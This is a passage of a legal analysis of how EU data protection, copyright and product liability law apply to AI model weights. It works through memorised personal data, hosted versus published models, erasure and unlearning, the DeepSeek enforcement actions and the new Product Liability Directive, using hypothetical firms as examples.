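The token argument would also imply that ordinary text files hold no personal data, since they contain only numbers that stand for letters, and the number for "M" identifies nobody. The EDPB replies that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, if software can recover it. The Hamburg Commissioner points out that a text file or an encrypted message can be turned back into the original exactly, while no key restores a model's whole training set. But the GDPR protects each person separately, so the survival of one person's details in the weights would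 be enough to make them personal data.

The argument from effort is stronger, though newer evidence has weakened it. Recovering most of a novel from Gemini took a plain request and cost $2.44. Firm A can also check results against the training data, because it has that data and the EDPB's test includes the controller's own means. If a developer publishes the training data, anyone can make the comparison. Full openness can therefore make it harder to call a model anonymous, even though it helps with the AI Act's transparency aims.

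The Commissioner's point about coincidence is stronger for short facts than for long texts. Cooper and colleagues found no realistic chance that a model would reproduce 50 fragments of a book outside its training data. But a birthplace or a job title may take only two or three fragments, and a model can guess those. Since personal data are often short, some apparent leaks will be guesses. A careful test should therefore measure how well a model guesses details about people who weren't in its training data.

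Most later statements side with the EDPB. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) argues that the GDPR continues to apply after training to a model that has memorised data about identifiable people. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), accepts that language models can reproduce personal information word for word. *Language models with and without personal data*, an analysis by the law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It treats the few memorised details as pseudonymised data, which identify someone only with the help of a key, in this case the prompt. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key depends on the application.

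I think the EDPB's approach is more convincing because it is based on what people can get out of a model. The Hamburg paper is a discussion paper, while authorities are supposed to take utmost account of the EDPB's opinion. But only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

### Two courts on copies in weights

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law, and two of them disagreed in November 2025. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the ruling means that song lyrics can be infringing copies both when the model has memorised them and when they appear in its answers. The case was under appeal in January 2026.

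Getty Images sued Stability AI, which published the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its claim about training, which took place outside the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But it rejected the claim because the weights didn't store or reproduce Getty's pictures, even though Stability had copied pictures to train the model. Getty obtained permission to appeal on this point.

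The rulings conflict less than they seem to. In the Munich case, simple prompts produced the lyrics, which was direct evidence of memorisation. The London court decided its case on the basis that the model held no copies. Both outcomes fit Cooper and colleagues' finding that a model can memorise one work almost completely and another hardly at all.

Neither case decides what counts as personal data. Copyright protects how an author expressed something, so a model that paraphrases a biography may copy nothing and still reveal where its subject lives. The GDPR can also cover false statements about a person. Conversely, Cooper and colleagues note that a memorised copy may matter to copyright law even if nobody can practically extract it, while the EDPB's test depends on practical extraction.

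If the Munich view prevails, a developer that publishes weights also distributes the copies inside them. American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and Cooper and colleagues warn that this power could extend to models. Such an order would end the use of the infringing version of a hosted model. If the weights were published, it would cover the developer's own files and perhaps the repository's.

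### How hosting can change the result

The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) turns the EDPB's test into a procedure for developers. A developer that trained a model on personal data first looks for warning signs, such as names or exact birth dates in the data, rare records, duplicates, many weights relative to the amount of data, and a model that generates text similar to its training data. If these signs call for testing, the developer starts with simple attacks and moves to harder ones. In one of the CNIL's examples, a language model trained on unmodified public datasets must be tested.

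The developer can stop after the first successful attack, but it must then assume every type of personal data in the training set is just as easy to extract. In one of the CNIL's examples, a hospital trains a model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports. Simple queries extract some of the public data. If the hospital stops there, it has to assume the medical reports are just as easy to extract. Further tests might show that they are much harder to extract, which would reduce the precautions the hospital needs to take.

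According to the CNIL, use of a system can fall outside the GDPR even if the model inside it isn't anonymous and remains covered, provided the system's safeguards make it very unlikely that users could identify anyone. Users must have no way to reach or copy the model itself. The company building the system can also restrict who uses it, alter its answers and watch for attacks. The company must test the whole system in every case, and the CNIL recommends giving users enough documentation to check the result.

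This route isn't available for published weights, because its first condition is that users can't obtain the model. The same weights can therefore be personal data for people who download them but not for users of a hosted service.

### Firm A's weights

Suppose Firm A tests its model for the contact details of 10,000 people in its training data. With direct access to the weights, its testers recover 12 people's phone numbers. Through the API, where Firm A filters answers and blocks repeated attempts, they recover none.

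The model isn't anonymous, because the likelihood must be insignificant for every person and it isn't for 12 of the 10,000, even though the average is only 0.12%. The four firms' positions depend on what they hold.

| Who | What they hold | Likely position under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | The weights and the training data | It applies to storing and publishing the weights |
| Firm A's API customers | Access to a tested system | Use of the system may fall outside |
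| Host B | A copy of the weights | It applies to storing them, though Host B's customers may be outside if it adds and tests its own safeguards |
| Clinic C | A copy of the weights | It applies to storing them, even if the staff use a well-protected system |
| Firm D | A copy, plus data from its own fine-tuning | It applies to both |

As the table shows, the CNIL's solution takes the use of a system outside the GDPR, but whoever runs the system still has a non-anonymous model on its servers. Hosting therefore helps Firm A's customers more than it helps Firm A. The CNIL has promised separate guidance on the duties of those who supply such models, including those who supply them to a company that plans to build a protected system around one.

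Before release, Firm A could remove the phone numbers and duplicates from its data and retrain, or keep the model behind its API. It could also publish the weights and accept that the GDPR applies. It would then need a legal basis for giving 12 people's phone numbers to anyone who asks, and that would be hard to find.

If the tests had recovered no personal data, Firm A could publish the model as anonymous, but that conclusion might not last. The CNIL recommends that developers recheck their analysis as attacks improve. If someone later extracts personal data, the developer must consider whether a data breach has occurred, and it must report a breach that puts people at risk to the authority within 72 hours. The developer isn't necessarily at fault if it tested properly and nobody could have foreseen the new attack. In serious cases, the CNIL may require it to retrain or delete the model.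 Firm A could do this for the model behind its API, but the published copies would still contain the data, and Clinic C might not know that the file it had received as anonymous was now personal data.

### The same data in different hands

A September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, supports the idea that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the means to link the codes to the people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the SRB hadn't told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their data.

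The law firm Legance (2026) explains that Deloitte had no reasonable means of reversing the coding. The same dataset could therefore be personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte. White & Case (2026), another law firm, contrasts this with the Court's earlier *Breyer* ruling, which companies had understood to make far more coded information personal. Because the SRB could identify the authors, it still had to inform them.

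Firm A, which has the weights and the training data, resembles the SRB. An API customer who can get no personal data out of the service resembles Deloitte. Someone who downloads the weights is not in Deloitte's position, because the download includes everything needed to query the model without limits. If VISCHER is right that the prompt is the key, anyone who knows a person's name already has part of that key.

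Firm A also can't rely on the ruling to argue that the weights are anonymous just because its own staff would never try to identify anyone from them. In a 2023 case on vehicle identification numbers, the Court held that data can be personal for a company that supplies them if the recipients have reasonable means of identifying people. When Firm A publishes weights, anyone can be a recipient, including the most skilled attackers.

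### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to write this relative test into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

The EDPB and the EDPS opposed both proposals in February 2026. They wanted the definition to "say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *Leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition of personal data*. Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, deleted both from their drafts. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (April 2026) describes a replacement. A new Article 29a would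 move the "means reasonably likely to be used" test from the recitals into the law itself, and the EDPB would issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people.

Supporters of the Commission's approach were disappointed. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the relative test survived only in a recital, and that the body that enforces the law shouldn't also define its scope. The concern is fair, but the Court's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* applies whether or not the definition changes.

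The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that EU governments had settled their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

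The Commission's new definition of personal data would have changed less for published weights than for hosted models. Under either definition, a clinic that holds a model and can query it freely would struggle to show that it has no means of identifying anyone. The new definition would have given API customers a clearer rule.

Another part of the package could matter more to developers. In April the Council's draft dropped a special provision on AI because data protection authorities had already confirmed that companies can rely on "legitimate interest" to develop and run AI. This legal basis allows processing without consent if the company's interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned. A version of the provision returned in the October text as Article 88bis. The privacy group noyb, which campaigns against it, claims in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans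 for AI companies* (2026) that the article would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful. Rudl is more cautious, saying that training would remain subject to the GDPR's existing rules on legitimate interest, including the right to object.

If noyb's reading is right, it would be much easier for Firm A to justify publishing weights that contain personal data, and for Clinic C to justify downloading them. Both would still have to keep the data secure, inform people and deal with objections, so it would still matter whether the weights count as personal data. The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate the final text with the Council.

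## Prompts, erasure requests and the checks a deployer owes under the GDPR

Whatever the courts decide about weights, the GDPR applies to the personal data that people type into a model. Up to three bodies of personal data surround a model, and different companies may hold them:

- the training set, which the developer collected
- the details of people that the weights retain, which everyone with a copy of the weights holds
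- the prompts, uploaded files and logs of the people who use the model.

User data exists only where someone runs the model. Firm A receives prompts through its API, but if it published its weights and ran no service, it would have no prompts to protect.

If a developer trains a model on conversations from its own chatbot, the weights may retain parts of them. If it then publishes the weights, anyone could download those private passages, and the developer couldn't take them back. A developer that publishes weights therefore has more reason than a host to keep its users' conversations out of training.

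### Who answers for prompts

When a business uses a hosted model, the business usually decides what the data are for, which makes it the controller. The host is then a processor, the GDPR's term for a company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf. A host that uses the prompts for its own purposes, such as training, becomes a controller for that use. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public is normally the controller.

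Suppose Clinic C tries the model through Firm A's API, and its doctors type in patients' symptoms. The clinic needs a contract that limits what Firm A may do with the prompts. If the clinic moves to Host B, it needs the same kind of contract with Host B, and Firm A no longer receives the prompts. If the clinic runs the weights on its own machines, no outside company needs to see the prompts.

| Duty | Firm A's API or Host B | Clinic C's own machines |
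|---|---|---|
| Delete prompts and logs that nobody needs any more | The customer sets the period and the host deletes | The clinic does both |
| Protect data that leave the EU | Applies if the host stores or opens the data abroad | Applies only if the clinic sends data out |
| Keep the data secure | The host and the customer | The clinic |
| Report a breach | The host tells the customer, who tells the authority | The clinic tells the authority |

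If thieves copy a week of Host B's logs, Host B must tell its business customers without undue delay. Each customer then has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify its data protection authority. If the risk is high, the customer must also tell the people concerned. Host B is the controller for its public chat page, so it must notify the authority itself about that page's users. Firm A, which made the model, has no duty and may never hear of the theft.

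Running the model locally isn't necessarily safer, because Clinic C then has to secure its own server and detect break-ins itself, and a specialist host may be better at both. The clinic also has to decide how long to keep its logs. It needs them to investigate a wrong dose, but the GDPR doesn't let it keep them indefinitely.

The GDPR restricts sending personal data outside the EU unless the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate or the sender provides safeguards, such as standard contractual clauses. Downloading weights sends no patient data out of the EU, even if the developer is Chinese, and the weights can't send data anywhere by themselves. The software that runs them can, for example if it reports errors to its maker or passes questions to a web search, so the clinic should check what its installation connects to.

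### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek publishes model weights and also runs a chatbot on its own servers. In 2025 authorities in Italy, South Korea and Germany acted against the chatbot and the company's handling of user data, while the weights stayed available.

*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), an order from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed a "definitive limitation" on two DeepSeek companies' processing of data about people in Italy. Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR gives authorities this power. The order took effect when the companies received it, and the Garante left any further measures until the end of its investigation.

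According to datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*, DeepSeek's app wasn't in the Italian app stores, but people in Italy used the web version, which brought the company under the GDPR. The Garante found that the company had breached its duty to cooperate by not specifying how it processed data. It also objected that the privacy policy was only in English.

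D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* describes DeepSeek as an open-source model, but the Garante's order covers only processing within the DeepSeek service. A clinic in Rome that ran the weights on its own server was not covered.

In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 while the privacy regulator examined its practices. Downloads resumed in April.

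The German case concerned transfers of users' data to China. On May 6, 2025, Berlin's data protection authority asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop the transfers or meet the legal requirements for them, according to Information Security Buzz. DeepSeek did not comply, and on June 27 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Commissioner Meike Kamp said DeepSeek hadn't shown that German users' data had equivalent protection in China, where the authorities have far-reaching access to companies' data and users lack enforceable rights (heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*).

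The Berlin authority relied on Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content but leaves the platform to decide what to do. The app was still available in August. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that Google said it didn't intend to remove the app and that Apple had not responded.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* calls this route shaky and argues that the GDPR's chapter on transfers doesn't apply. The argument has some support, because the EDPB's guidelines on transfers require an exporter, and people who type their own data into a foreign company's app don't count as one. DeepSeek would still need a legal basis for processing its users' data, and would owe them security and transparency. If Host B sends its customers' prompts to servers in China, however, it is an exporter and the transfer rules apply.

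The German objections all depended on where user data went, so they don't apply to a European company that runs DeepSeek's published weights on computers in Europe. But a clinic that does this still has to consider whether DeepSeek trained the model lawfully, which these measures didn't settle.

### Asking what a model holds

People can exercise their GDPR rights over the training set, and also over the model if it isn't anonymous. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) explains how the regulator expects developers to respond.

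Firm A's testers recovered the phone numbers of 12 people from its weights. Suppose one of those people asks Firm A for a copy of her data. Firm A doesn't have to keep names or the training set just to answer such requests. If it can't find her, it must tell her so where possible and let her supply more information, such as a username or the address of a web page that mentions her. If it finds her, it should send her an understandable copy that includes any labels it added.

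Searching the model takes longer. If Firm A still has the training set, it can look for the teacher there and then check whether the model completes the passages about her. Otherwise it can test the model with prompts based on the kinds of data it used. She can also send Firm A prompts that she thinks reveal her data. The EDPB similarly suggests that developers let people report leaks and explain how to reproduce them.

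If the model reveals her number, the CNIL expects Firm A to confirm this and give her examples of the output. If Firm A finds nothing in its tests but can't rule out memorisation, it should tell her that.

Host B and Clinic C may get similar requests because they hold the same weights, but they don't have the training set. They also can't run the best-developed tests, which have to begin before the model is trained. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer plants random facts, called canaries, in the training data and later checks whether the model leaks them. These tests measure a model's general tendency to leak, so the results may not answer one person's request.

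Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller doesn't have to collect extra data just to identify someone. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that controllers could exploit this rule by routinely answering that they can't identify anyone in a model. A fair minimum would be to require every controller to run the prompts a person supplies before giving that answer.

The data may not come from the model, because many systems search a set of documents or the web and add the results to the prompt. If a clinic's assistant reveals an old address from the clinic's own files, the clinic can delete it there. The person should therefore contact whoever added the documents, not the model's developer.

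### When a company must erase or correct data in a model

The right to erasure has conditions and exceptions. The CNIL weighs how sensitive the data are and how much harm a leak would do against the cost and feasibility of a remedy. It gives two examples:

- A public figure asks a developer to erase them from a large language model that draws on many public sources and properly informs its users. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse.
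- A customer discovers that an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of their claim. The developer must in principle propose a solution.

Errors in a model's output can matter as much as leaks of personal data. A person may object because a model wrongly presents them as a criminal or as dead, even if the training data contained no such claim.

Retraining on a corrected dataset is the most thorough remedy. However, a company normally has one month to respond to a request, which it can extend by two months for complex cases. Repeating Firm A's training run would take 1,000 H100 chips about 174 days, so finishing within a month would take about 5,800 chips running continuously. The CNIL therefore accepts periodic retraining that deals with many requests together, with filters in the meantime.

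Juliussen and colleagues, whom Graßhoff and colleagues cite, go further than the CNIL and argue that people can demand full retraining because no other method has a proven guarantee. I find the CNIL's position more realistic, since a developer that retrained for every request would never finish, but that position works only if the alternative remedies protect people.

### How reliable is unlearning?

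Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data without repeating the whole training run. Exact methods guarantee that the resulting model behaves as if it had never seen the data. For example, a developer can divide the training data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. Erasing one record then requires retraining only the model that used it. Developers don't normally build large language models this way, so exact unlearning is rarely available for these models.

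Approximate methods adjust the finished weights, for example through further training that makes the unwanted text less likely. They are much cheaper, but they suppress the data's influence instead of removing it. In their survey of the research, Graßhoff and colleagues describe several problems:

- Traces of the data may remain, and there is no standard way to check.
- The model usually performs worse than a retrained one, and the loss can grow steeply as a developer removes more data.
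- Accuracy may fall more for some groups of people than for others.
- Someone who can query the model before and after unlearning can compare the two and sometimes reconstruct the removed data.

The last problem is especially serious for published weights. A host can switch off the old version, so outsiders can compare it with the new one only if they saved its answers beforehand. Published weights stay available, so anyone can compare the two versions at any time, and a corrected release could point an attacker towards the retired teacher's phone number. Firm A can reduce this risk by correcting many people's data in one release and by retraining instead of making small adjustments, but it can't withdraw the old version from circulation.

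### Filters

A filter blocks personal data in a model's answers but doesn't remove it from the weights. The CNIL accepts filters when retraining is disproportionate, if the company shows that they are effective and that nobody can circumvent them. It prefers general rules, such as detecting and replacing names and contact details in answers, to a blacklist of people who have objected. A blacklist can reveal who is on it, because the model answers differently when those names come up.

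The model's provider should give companies that deploy the model the means to apply such filters. For a public download, a blacklist is almost absurd, because Firm A would have to publish a list of people who had asked it to erase their data, next to a model that still contained the data.

General rules don't create that problem, but an operator can leave them out. A filter shipped with the weights therefore can't meet the CNIL's condition for people who hold their own copy, though it could for Host B's customers, who can't access the weights.

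| Response to a request | On Firm A's API | For copies other people hold |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Every customer gets the new version | Each operator decides whether to install it |
| Unlearn the data | Same, though traces may remain | Same, and anyone can compare the versions |
| Filter the answers | Works if it resists attempts to get around it | Works only where the operator runs it |
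| Require updates by contract | Unnecessary | Binds people who accepted the term |

### Telling people who already have the weights

Graßhoff and colleagues distinguish three situations after a company corrects a model. If the company offers the model only as a service, it updates its own copy. If it has given the model to particular firms, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to notify them of the correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it has published the model, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, taking account of technology and cost, to inform other controllers of an erasure request, but not of a correction.

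People therefore get less protection against false statements than against leaked ones. If Firm A's model wrongly calls the teacher a convicted thief, she may do better to request erasure than correction.

The CNIL expects developers to supply known recipients with the updated model and, if necessary, to require them by contract to use only a current version. Firm A could do this with a few corporate customers, but not under the Apache licence. An update clause in a new licence would raise the same doubt about the AI Act's open-source exemption as a recall clause would.

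For published weights, Firm A can replace the files and post a notice, as it would after an incident, but the notice shouldn't name the teacher. Graßhoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to inform everyone who has downloaded a popular model, and note that Meta's Llama models have more than a billion downloads. They suggest that published models could come with an update mechanism like those in ordinary software. The programs that run models could check for new versions, but operators could switch off the checks.

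Models built from the weights are also likely to inherit the personal data, as the CNIL's *Open source AI project* explains. Graßhoff and colleagues call such derivatives "models in the dark". A person who finds their data in Firm D's model may not know that it came from Firm A's, and a correction by Firm A doesn't fix Firm D's version. Genmod, the CNIL's tracing tool, can help find published derivatives.

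For people whose details are in published weights, then, the GDPR's remedies mostly reach future copies.

### Models trained on unlawful data

Companies sometimes train models on data they had no right to use. In its December 2024 opinion, the EDPB considered how this affects later use of the model in three scenarios.

Suppose Firm A trained a model on customer records that it had no legal basis to use, the model retains personal data from those records, and Firm A now offers the model through its own API. If an authority orders Firm A to delete the data, it can't keep using them through the API. Without such an order, the authority has to decide case by case whether training and running the model serve separate purposes, and how far the unlawful training affects the lawfulness of the API. If Firm A relies on legitimate interest to run the API, the unlawful training counts against it.

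**A company other than the developer runs the model, and the model retains personal data.** Host B and Clinic C are in this position. Each is responsible for the lawfulness of its own processing, so the authority examines them separately from Firm A. The authority should consider whether they appropriately assessed how Firm A trained the model. If Firm A erases data, it may have to notify them.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully but can demonstrate that it made the model anonymous before anyone ran it, the GDPR doesn't apply to running the model. The GDPR still covers prompts that contain personal data, but the unlawful training doesn't make processing those prompts unlawful.

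The last rule gives developers a good reason to remove personal data. It also lets them keep a product built from data they had no right to use, though authorities can still punish the original breach.

Authorities can impose a fine, temporarily limit the processing or order a company to erase part of a dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, they can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, where this is proportionate. National law can add further restrictions, such as the Italian rule, noted by the EDPB, that forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

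If Firm A has published the model, an erasure order against Firm A doesn't cover copies held by others, just as a court order to destroy infringing copies wouldn't. The authority would need separate measures against Host B and Clinic C. But a public decision changes their legal position, because they can no longer plausibly claim not to know that the training was unlawful. The order can therefore discourage professional users from using the model. It would have little effect on hobbyists, whose private use is outside the GDPR.

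### How a clinic could check a model

The EDPB expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check where the training data came from, whether it came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. How detailed the check must be depends on the risks to the people whose data was used in training. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Data Protection And Training AI Models* (2024), a law firm commentary, concludes that companies need to assess every model before deployment, including new AI features in tools they already use.

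Clinic C has only the files it downloaded and whatever Firm A has published. It could work through these questions:

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Which model is this, and what did its developer build it from? | The model card and Genmod |
| Where did the training data come from? | The AI Act training summary and the model card |
| Has an authority or court found an infringement? | Published decisions and news reports |
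| Did the developer test whether people can extract personal data? | The model card or technical report |
| Which risks remain, and which safeguards does the developer recommend? | The documentation for deployers |

The training summary is the most useful new source, because even developers with the open-source exemption must publish one. A model card can contain answers to some of the other questions, but Chae and colleagues' findings suggest that few contain detailed ones. A developer is unlikely to list its own infringements, so the clinic has to search for them separately.

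The CNIL considers it good practice for a developer that concludes its model is anonymous to share its analysis. A model card that links to such an analysis would let the clinic finish most of its check in an afternoon. If the card doesn't cover sources or tests, the clinic can write to the developer, choose another model or test the weights itself. Because it holds the weights, it can run as many queries as it likes, but its tests can't show whether the developer had a legal basis for collecting the data.

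How thorough the checks must be depends on the use. A model that drafts letters for ten doctors exposes the people in its training data to little risk, so a short written assessment should be enough. Host B serves thousands of strangers and should check more thoroughly. The EDPB also gives weight to filters and access limits that the deploying company can't get around. An API customer can cite those, but Clinic C can't, because it controls its copy of the model.

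The Italian order against DeepSeek shows the limits of a search for infringements. It concerned how the service processed the data of people in Italy, and it is not a finding that DeepSeek trained its weights unlawfully. A clinic considering those weights should still note that the company failed to explain its processing to a regulator, because the clinic needs similar explanations for its own check.

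The question will come up again when Clinic C finishes its recruiting tool. As the provider of a high-risk system, the clinic will have to sign an EU declaration stating, among other things, that the system complies with data protection law. That statement would cover a model whose training the clinic knows about only from Firm A's documents. Authorities may take the declaration into account, but the EDPB doesn't treat it as conclusive.

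### Missing guidance on the AI supply chain

In July 2025 the CNIL announced upcoming recommendations on the GDPR responsibilities of companies along the AI supply chain, including those that design, reuse and integrate models. It planned to release them for public consultation in the second half of the year. It also promised to clarify the rules for non-anonymous models and to study open source.

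The CNIL appears not to have published its promised guidance on how duties divide between AI providers and deployers. In January 2026 its page on data subjects' rights still listed a sheet on the subject as coming "soon". The CNIL's *AI how-to sheets* lists 13 sheets, none on the supply chain or open-source release. Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* reports that the CNIL's 2026 programme, which MLex's *French data watchdog announces support plan to implement GDPR, AI Act* (2026) dates to April 3, again included work on non-anonymous models. In late September the newest items on the CNIL's AI page were a survey of data protection officers and the Genmod update.

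In June 2024 the CNIL consulted on a draft sheet about relying on legitimate interest to release open-source models (CNIL, 2025), but the final list of sheets includes none on this subject. According to LexBlog, the draft recommended transparency, technical security, ways for people to exercise their rights, and legal measures such as licences that restrict reuse.

The recommendation on licences would put developers in a difficult position. A restrictive licence could help Firm A justify publishing weights that contain personal data, but it could also disqualify the firm from the AI Act's open-source exemption. If the CNIL takes up the idea again, it should specify which restrictions it means and check whether they pass the European Commission's licence test.

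## Liability for harm caused with released weights

An authority can fine a company for breaking the AI Act even if nobody was hurt, and the fine doesn't go to victims. A liability claim is brought by an injured person, who seeks compensation in court and usually has to prove what happened. A company can owe compensation even if it met every duty in the AI Act, and breaking one of those duties doesn't automatically make it liable.

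### What the new Directive covers

Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturer was careful. Lawyers disputed whether the 1985 rules covered software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) ends that dispute by listing software among the products. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. (The original text said December 9, and a correction in May 2026 moved the date by a day.)

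The old rules still apply to earlier products, including every model published so far. A later version counts as a new product only if it changes the model substantially. If Clinic C builds a system in 2027 on weights that Firm A published in 2025, the new rules apply to the clinic's system, but it is unclear whether they apply to Firm A's share of the liability.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

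- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work
- loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

Someone whom the clinic's recruiting tool unfairly rejects can't claim under the Directive, because discrimination alone doesn't create liability under it. Neither does an invasion of privacy, so the teacher whose phone number Firm A's model reveals would need to use the GDPR instead. A company can't claim either if an attacker uses Firm A's model to break into its network.

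### Which countries have passed the new rules

The EU Product Liability Directive binds governments, which must turn it into national law by December 9, 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

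According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), Germany's parliament passed the new product liability act on October 8 and the government published it on October 27. In Austria, a ministry draft had gone through consultation by December 4, but the government hadn't yet sent a bill to parliament.

Delay matters because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A patient in a country without a new law would have to rely on the old one, although courts must interpret national law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

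National laws will also differ in places. The Directive lets a company escape liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge available couldn't have revealed the defect. Germany keeps this defence with an exception for genetic engineering, while Finland excludes it. A developer could therefore owe compensation in Finland, but not in Germany, for a defect that no test could have found.

### Are model weights a product?

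Recital 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, pre-publication text) covers both installed and cloud-based software, and names AI systems among its examples. Host B therefore can't argue that it sells a service rather than a product.

Weights are a harder case because the recital treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers but doesn't mention models. It also excludes information, including "the mere source code of software". Firm A could argue that a file of numbers is closer to source code than to a working program, because it does nothing until someone runs it.

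Firm A probably can't avoid liability this way. The Directive also makes the maker of a defective component liable, and a component can be anything, tangible or intangible, that a manufacturer builds into a product. The notes to the German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) explain that a component's maker can be liable even if the component isn't a product in its own right. In an example from MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, a person hit by a car because of an AI component could sue the AI company as well as the carmaker.

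A defendant may also argue that a wrong drug dose is information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper containing harmful health advice wasn't a defective product. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* asks whether the new rules will cover chatbots. The courts haven't decided this, but I think the rules do apply when a chatbot gives a dangerous dose, because software calculates the dose when someone runs it, whereas a newspaper prints what an author wrote. Recital 13 covers software because running it can cause damage.

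### Does a paid API make free weights commercial?

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of ...". Under recital 14, uploading software to an open repository isn't in itself a commercial supply, and non-profit organisations normally fall outside the rules. The supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or if it requires personal data and uses that data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

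The recital doesn't discuss a company that gives away a model's weights and also sells access to the model. The German notes repeat the recital and don't address this case either.

The Directive defines a commercial supply as one made in the course of business "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so Firm A may be making one even though it charges nothing for the download and asks for no data. Recital 26 gives the example of products that a company hands out in a sponsoring campaign. Published weights can work similarly, since they advertise the API and attract developers who may later pay for it. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also treats offering a platform through which a company sells other services as a sign of commercial activity. Januschewsky, a first-time app developer, suspects that a business context will count for more than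 a price of zero.

Firm A's weights are therefore probably a commercial supply. The same release can still qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, because the Commission accepts optional paid services alongside an open model. inno3's *Open source and AI* notes that the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Directive set different criteria for their open-source exemptions. A developer that has checked one exemption still has to check the others.

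The licence matters less for liability than it does under the AI Act. A university that releases weights for research use only isn't liable as a manufacturer, because it hasn't supplied them commercially, even though the licence isn't open source.

When a business builds non-commercial software into its product, the business alone is liable for defects in that software (recital 15). If the university's weights caused a patient's injury, Clinic C would have to compensate the patient and couldn't recover the money from the university under the Directive. A clinic choosing between two equally good models therefore has a financial reason to prefer the one from a company.

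### Changing someone else's model

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer. Product safety law decides what counts as substantial. If it has no test for the product, a modification is substantial when it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee.
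- It creates a new danger, changes the danger or increases the risk.

The Directive has no compute threshold like the AI Act's one-third rule for models, so fine-tuning on a few dozen examples could make someone a manufacturer if it removes the model's refusals. If Firm D sells its fine-tuned model under its own name, it will usually be a manufacturer anyway, because it developed a product.

A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This defence is easier to use for a car with new brakes than for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change every weight. Firm D's most practical evidence would come from running the same prompts on the original weights, which are still public. If the original model gives the same wrong dose, Firm D has a good argument that its changes didn't cause the fault.

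The difficult question for Firm A is whether Firm D's changes were "outside the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer controls modifications that it "authorises or consents to", and the Apache licence expressly lets anyone modify the weights. On a literal reading, Firm A would be liable for every dangerous version that third parties make.

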